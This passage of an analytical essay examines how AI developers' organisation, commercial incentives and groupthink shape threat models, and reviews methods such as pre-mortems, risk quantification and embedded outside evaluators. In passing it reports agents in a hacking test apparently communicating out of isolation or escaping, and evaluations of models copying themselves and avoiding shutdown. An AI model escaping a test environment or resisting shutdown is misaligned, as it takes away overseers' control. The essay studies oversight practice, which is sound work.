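The argument for spreading the work is that people who work alongside the engineers find out about new abilities sooner. A biologist in the group that trains a model might notice a worrying result while the training can still change, whereas a separate assessor might first see the model a month before release. TNW adds that warnings sent to a central team may be filed and forgotten. The old structure doesn't prove that centralisation works either, since the Preparedness team existed in June, when staff let the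 ExploitGym test continue.

As OpenAI describes it, its arrangement combines the two approaches. The three leaders match the three tracked domains in its Preparedness Framework, and both Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can look across all three. The weakness is that staffing now follows the company's list of risks. Persuasion has no leader among those OpenAI described, so someone worried about it would have to convince Jain or the advisory group to address it. How well this works depends on how much time Jain and the group spend on dangers that no domain leader raises.

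### What red teamers say about being heard

*Organization Matters* provides some direct evidence about such obstacles from 17 interviews. All the participants worked in China, ten of them at technology companies and most of the others at universities. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers don't name any frontier developer, and much of the work concerned offensive or false content. The interviews therefore help show how a warning can get lost, but not how often this happens at OpenAI or Anthropic.

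Testing often started only after developers had finished building the system, and sometimes just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage is expensive and delays the product. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the defenders should win. Another described breaking into a weather-forecasting system and pausing its sensors. His managers ordered the team to stop the attacks, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

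These testers had found a problem, and their managers knew about it. The managers' wish to avoid trouble determined whether anyone acted, so when a warning is said to have been "not heard", someone may have had an interest in ignoring it. Status probably mattered too. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers.

An engineer at an online retailer described a more obvious commercial motive. She said the company put shareholders first and wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least". By her account, regulators were unlikely to single out such a company, and being the safest would make the product worse for customers. If many companies reason like this, a regulator who punishes only the worst offender will have little effect on the rest.

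Other participants worked in ways that made it hard to think of new risks. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team monitored a list of keywords, and their discussions covered only those words. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see if the chatbot would repeat them. Someone doing this job well could still miss any harm that involved none of the listed words.

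The interviews give reasons both for and against putting testers in the development group. Including them from the start could prevent late testing. But one university researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model become less creative and tend to look for faults where the developers already expect them. Testers inside the group may therefore find faults earlier but miss more of the ones the developers don't expect.

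### What companies choose to research

Published research offers another way to look for commercial influence. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, looking for technical work relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents.

| Research area | Share of papers |
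|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| Deliberately building small misaligned models to study | 1% |
| Safety of interactions between AI systems | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues then considered how each area might affect a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback does well on all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Deliberately building a deceptive model might alarm the public and encourage regulation. It might also make the company easier to sue, by showing that it knew what could go wrong. A company benefits from having safety evaluations, but also from making them easy to pass.

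Of the two largest research areas, interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well. It accounted for nearly a quarter of the papers, although its commercial benefits were indirect. Most of those papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason. Anthropic researchers also pioneered the study of deliberately misaligned models, contrary to what one would expect from the company's incentives. The analysis left out companies' values and unpublished research, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from commercial interest.

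A count of zero does not necessarily mean that a company did no research on a topic. Google DeepMind had published work on how AI agents cooperate, but it fell outside the search criteria. Still, Delaney and colleagues expected research on interactions between AI systems to progress slowly without outside funding, partly because blame is hard to assign when several systems cause harm together. Two years later, the attack on Hugging Face involved such interactions, though blame was clear because all the agents belonged to one company. OpenAI's heavy use of monitors since then fits the prediction that companies would take up research on control once it looked promising.

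*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to March 2025 and included harms that appear only when people use a product. It covered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to avoid studying harm from their own products.

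However, the figure for universities was only 6%. Universities don't sell chatbots, so commercial interest can't directly explain why they neglected these subjects nearly as much. University researchers may have lacked data, because companies hold the records of how people use their products. In that case the companies' interest in secrecy could still be part of the cause. But it may also be easier for everyone to test a model in a laboratory than to measure its effects on the public. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they could have missed relevant work in both groups.

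### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can also change its promises when keeping them might hurt its business. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

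Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to study the most capable models. This is a serious argument if competitors would in fact carry on, but its weakness is that every developer can use it, and no developer will pause if they all do.

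The timing is some evidence for a commercial explanation. In the same month, Anthropic warned that it might soon be unable to rule out that its models had reached its next weapons threshold, so the pledge might soon have required a pause. But a company that sincerely believed the argument would also have reconsidered the pledge once a pause became a real possibility. Anthropic still accepted some delays, such as its April freeze on reinforcement learning tasks. Whatever its motive, outsiders can no longer hold it to a pledge to pause.

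### Staff who object and staff who leave

People at AI companies disagree in public more than one would expect from a simple account of groupthink. The clearest example is the July letter on slowing automated AI development. Anyone who saw it would find it hard to maintain the false belief that everyone agrees, which Janis called the illusion of unanimity.

But Janis's theory is about small groups making particular decisions. Signing a letter with a thousand others is also much safer than telling your manager, in a meeting of eight people, that a model isn't ready. The letter is good evidence against the idea that employees in general are afraid to express any doubt, but weak evidence about what happens when a safety team decides whether a result crosses a threshold.

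Someone who disagrees with their employer about speed could also sign the letter while agreeing with every risk domain in the company's framework. The letter may even reflect a shared assumption, since automated AI research is one of the dangers that company researchers already discuss most. We would want to see staff argue that a company has chosen the wrong attacker or left out a domain before concluding that it tolerates disagreement about its threat models.

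People who resign sometimes give more detail. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said when he left in 2024 that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products". He said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. By his account, the leaders knew about the danger but gave it too few resources. Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to look for other evidence but not to dismiss his account.

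Others have left for different reasons. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left OpenAI later in 2024, largely because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned in February 2026 as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She warned that advertising based on people's private conversations could be used to manipulate them. OpenAI had removed this kind of harm from its Preparedness Framework the year before.

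Outsiders can learn very little from many departures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a series of exits from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, including those of Heidecke and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Without knowing why they left, we can't count these exits as protests. ETV Bharat reports that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. That instability might make people leave even if they agreed with the company about every risk.

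People who leave and explain why aren't a representative sample of staff either. They may be more worried than their colleagues, have more savings or find it easier to get another job. Someone who thinks the company spends too much on safety might also leave, but is less likely to write a public warning. Staff who have doubts but stay may keep quiet because they are afraid, or because they think they can do more good from inside.

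Departures can also make the remaining team more unanimous, even as the public sees more dissent from the company. Suppose three people on a ten-person safety team doubt the company's threat model, and two of them resign in protest. The third then has to argue alone against seven colleagues.

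## Methods for challenging a shared threat model

When the people who doubted a threat model have left the team, a manager can ask someone else to argue their side. This is devil's advocacy, one of several methods for challenging what a group believes. The methods address different problems. Getting quiet staff to speak won't help if none of them has thought of the danger, and neither new ideas nor franker meetings will do much if the company profits from ignoring it.

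### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A devil's advocate argues against the group's plan, whatever they personally believe. In dialectical inquiry, a related method, someone also draws up a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on both methods, people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. The results for dialectical inquiry were less conclusive. That is disappointing, because a team with a mistaken threat model needs a different set of assumptions as well as criticism of its own.

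In two papers published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. In one, people who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In the other, a devil's advocate led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Both findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

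A safety team would do well to look for someone who sincerely disagrees. Before July 2026, that might have been a security engineer who worried more about the agents in a hacking test than about the hackers they stood in for. A manager could give this person two weeks and full access to the test results. But managers can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, and objecting often may hurt a person's career. An assigned advocate is easier to find, but one with the same training as everyone else may dispute how skilled the novices are and never ask why the list of dangers is so short.

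### Imagining that the release went wrong

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. The leader announces that the project has been a disaster, everyone independently writes down possible reasons, and they take turns reading out one reason each until the group has heard them all. A safety team might start from the statement "It is six months after release, and our model has helped to cause a catastrophe."

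Because people write before they talk, the method should bring out facts that only one person knows and doubts that someone is too polite to mention. Klein's example is a military software project in which a previously silent team member pointed out that the program wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

The experimental evidence for premortems is thin, as Collins explains in *The premortem*. Klein's 2007 article cited only one study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), which found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened. Certainty mattered more than whether the event was in the past or the future. Klein wrote that the exercise improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons, but the experimenters hadn't assessed whether the reasons were good.

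Two later trials that Collins describes are more encouraging. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's drawbacks did. Lower confidence is useful only if it is warranted, so the second trial is more informative. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams that used either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo.

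Judges who didn't know which method a team had used rated the risks for creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project behind the scenario. Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing whether a method can find a danger missing from a threat model. But with four to six people in each team, there were at most 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same case.

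*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems made them less confident, but also more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

The participants worked alone on personal goals, so teams may behave differently. If the side effect carries over to teams, a safety team might list clever criminals and hostile states but overlook its own badly built tests. The leader could guard against this by asking for at least one failure that the company caused itself, and by assigning someone to follow up each serious reason for failure.

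### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses at the CIA to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting evidence for it. The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst tries to disprove the hypotheses and provisionally keeps the one with the least evidence against it.

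Suppose staff are investigating odd network traffic during a hacking test. It could come from agents doing the test properly, agents that have escaped, or an outside intruder. Heavy traffic fits all three explanations. Messages between agents that should be isolated from each other are strong evidence against the first, even if the agents are also making good progress on their tasks.

Paul Lehner and colleagues tested the method in 2008 on professionals, half of whom had experience of intelligence analysis. It reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, only among those without that experience. Participants mostly agreed on which hypothesis each piece of evidence supported, but they gave more weight to evidence that supported their own hypothesis, which a table of ticks and crosses doesn't prevent.

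In a later experiment, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. In related work, Mandel and colleagues found that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. By contrast, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

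For a safety team, averaging private estimates takes less work than filling in large tables and is apparently more effective. However, neither method adds a hypothesis that nobody listed, so if all the analysts leave out escaped agents, the average will not account for them.

### Putting numbers on a threat model

Quantified risk modelling makes a team state its assumptions precisely enough for others to dispute them. Researchers at SaferAI set out a version of it in three papers in December 2025. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a test score is only an input to a risk estimate. They say a team must also work out how the ability being tested could lead to harm, and how likely and severe that harm would be. The other two papers, by Murray and colleagues, describe a method and apply it to cyberattacks.

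1. **Build scenarios.** The team chooses a few representative attacks.
2. **Split each scenario into steps.** A ransomware gang might have to get into a network, move between computers and encrypt the files.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** Historical records provide a starting point for each number in the expected-harm formula, and an expert reviews the result.
4. **Ask experts what AI would change.** They don't guess about "advanced AI" in general. They assume a model that can reliably solve a particular hacking task but nothing harder, then estimate each number. Each expert gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence in the range. They discuss their reasons as a group and then revise their estimates separately, without having to agree.
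5. **Combine the estimates.** A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each number from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them. It does this many times, which produces a range of possible totals. Using one expert at a time avoids mixing incompatible assumptions in the same total.
6. **Find what drives the result.** The team compares how much each number changed, and how much the experts disagreed about it.

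An invented example shows the last step:

| Case | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 5 | 10% | $1 million | $50 million |
| With AI | 120 | 6 | 15% | $1 million | $108 million |
| With AI, if it attracts more gangs | 200 | 6 | 15% | $1 million | $180 million |

AI roughly doubles the expected harm in the second row. Murray and colleagues use logarithms to divide such an increase among its causes, because the factors multiply together. The higher chance of success accounts for just over half the increase, and the extra gangs and extra attempts for about a quarter each. But if one expert expects 200 gangs where the others expect 120, that disagreement alone changes the estimate by $72 million, more than the whole increase in the second row. The team would learn more by studying what attracts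 criminals to this kind of attack than by running another test of the model's hacking skill.

The nine human experts in the real study disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. No single factor consistently drove the increase in risk across the nine scenarios.

Writing everything down also made strange results easier to trace. In two scenarios, the AI of late 2025 seemed to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts had expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages. A verbal rating of "moderate risk" could have hidden both problems.

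There is some evidence that reviewers can catch false estimates. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and showed all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to the three false ones. This test involved one reviewer in a field he knew well, and it did not check whether he would notice a missing scenario.

### Why a missing scenario stays missing

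A computer can draw thousands of values for each listed attack, but the range of totals will still leave out any attack that nobody described. More precise estimates may even make this problem worse by making the list look complete.

Attacks that have never happened also pose a technical problem, because the method involves estimating how much AI would increase existing numbers of attackers and attempts. If those numbers are zero, doubling them still gives zero. Someone has to come up with an absolute figure without a baseline, which Murray and colleagues consider a different kind of problem. They say that wholly novel threats need another approach.

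Rare disasters are hard to estimate even when they are on the list. Experts in the study estimated average harm, and people find it hard to allow for an event that is very unlikely but thousands of times worse than usual. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. Quantified modelling is therefore best at correcting the weights a team gives to dangers it already knows. A team could first use a pre-mortem to extend the list, then quantify the dangers on it.

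### What structured disagreement achieved

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether long, well-organised debate brings people's views on AI risk closer together. Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, and most of the rest were experts on particular risks. They made forecasts over four months, first alone and then in teams, and the organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

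The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group moved much towards the other after hearing its arguments. This is evidence against the idea that people disagree about AI only because they haven't heard the other side.

In 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks on it. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times at the start.

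The participants learned where they disagreed. They had fairly similar expectations for the next few years, and over the next thousand years both groups gave AI a substantial chance of causing a very bad outcome. They differed more on how fast the world could change and on how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs. They also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds before 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the best questions would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups.

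In 2025, the institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. On four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI doing so by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

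These results favour the experts on the speed of AI progress, but they don't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all topics, the two groups' short-term forecasts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy didn't predict how worried they were about the long term.

A safety team shouldn't expect a debate to produce agreement, but it could still borrow the method. Before a hacking test, each member could privately write down the chance that an agent will reach the internet without permission. If the estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the team has found a disagreement worth investigating before the test. The team could also score the estimates afterwards, and written estimates are harder to revise in hindsight than memories.

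### Review from outside

All of these methods depend on who takes part. A developer can widen the range of views by publishing its threat models, so that outsiders can say which attacker or step they would change. Touzet and colleagues suggest going further. In one possible arrangement, developers would model their own risks, independent experts would audit the models, and a regulator would compare the results with a level of risk set in advance. Publishing the threat models would do little to counter a developer's commercial motive unless someone could require the developer to answer the criticism.

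Developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had run their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic reported concerning behaviour in two of OpenAI's older models, especially around misuse. A competitor has no reason to be lenient, and it bases its tests on its own assumptions about what might go wrong. But the two companies have read much of the same research, so they may well share some of those assumptions.

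Independent evaluators could bring a wider range of views. At a 2024 workshop, summarised in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury objected to a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". She wanted lawyers and auditors involved as well as AI specialists. Many speakers called for outside testers to have legal protection like that available to people who report flaws in ordinary software.

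An independent evaluator may remove a conflict of interest, but outsiders face the same scientific limits as the company's own staff and may still lack a good test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that test results often predict real behaviour poorly, and that many agents working together are harder to evaluate than a single model.

### The September pledges

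In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Evaluators normally test a finished model, but embedded evaluators would follow its development. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said they would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training and talk to staff.

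This access could address the failure to hear warnings. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in May might have seen the agents' messages and recognised them in the 27 June alert. The evaluator would have needed permission to see both the messages and the alert, and someone outside the chain of command to report to.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in talks with some evaluators.

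Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve whole reports but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might describe how to defeat a safeguard. But the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones readers need to judge the risk.

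Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In October, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

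OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts and would announce details within weeks. By then it had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would limit what an embedded evaluator could learn from staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

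### Would outside evaluators make different assumptions?

CNBC names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among the few small groups that AI developers are turning to. Some of their staff come from the same community as the developers' safety teams. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, previously worked at Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field.

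People who have spent years worrying about loss of control can still be good reviewers. They are well placed to notice agents escaping from a test, and they have no product to sell. They might have been more alarmed in June than the on-call staff were. They seem less likely to ask why a developer has no threshold for persuasion or concentration of power, although some people in the field worry about both.

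Faculty's staff may have more varied backgrounds, but Accenture has a commercial relationship with Anthropic. The developers may therefore have to choose between financially independent evaluators who think like the safety team and evaluators who think differently but have a reason to please the client. Using both kinds would be sensible, provided they report separately.

The terms of an evaluation could matter as much as who does it. OpenAI wants developers and evaluators to agree on the scope before testing begins. This protects both sides from later disputes, but if the scope is the company's existing list of risk domains, even an evaluator with a very unusual perspective will only check the company's assessment of risks it had already chosen to consider.

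A developer could find out with little effort whether an evaluator would bring new assumptions to its threat models. Before seeing those threat models, the evaluator would list the ten most serious ways a new model might cause harm, and the developer's staff would do the same. If nine of the ten matched, the evaluator might still be valuable for checking results, but the developer would need another source of new assumptions. If only four matched, the other six would be worth discussing before anyone designed a test.
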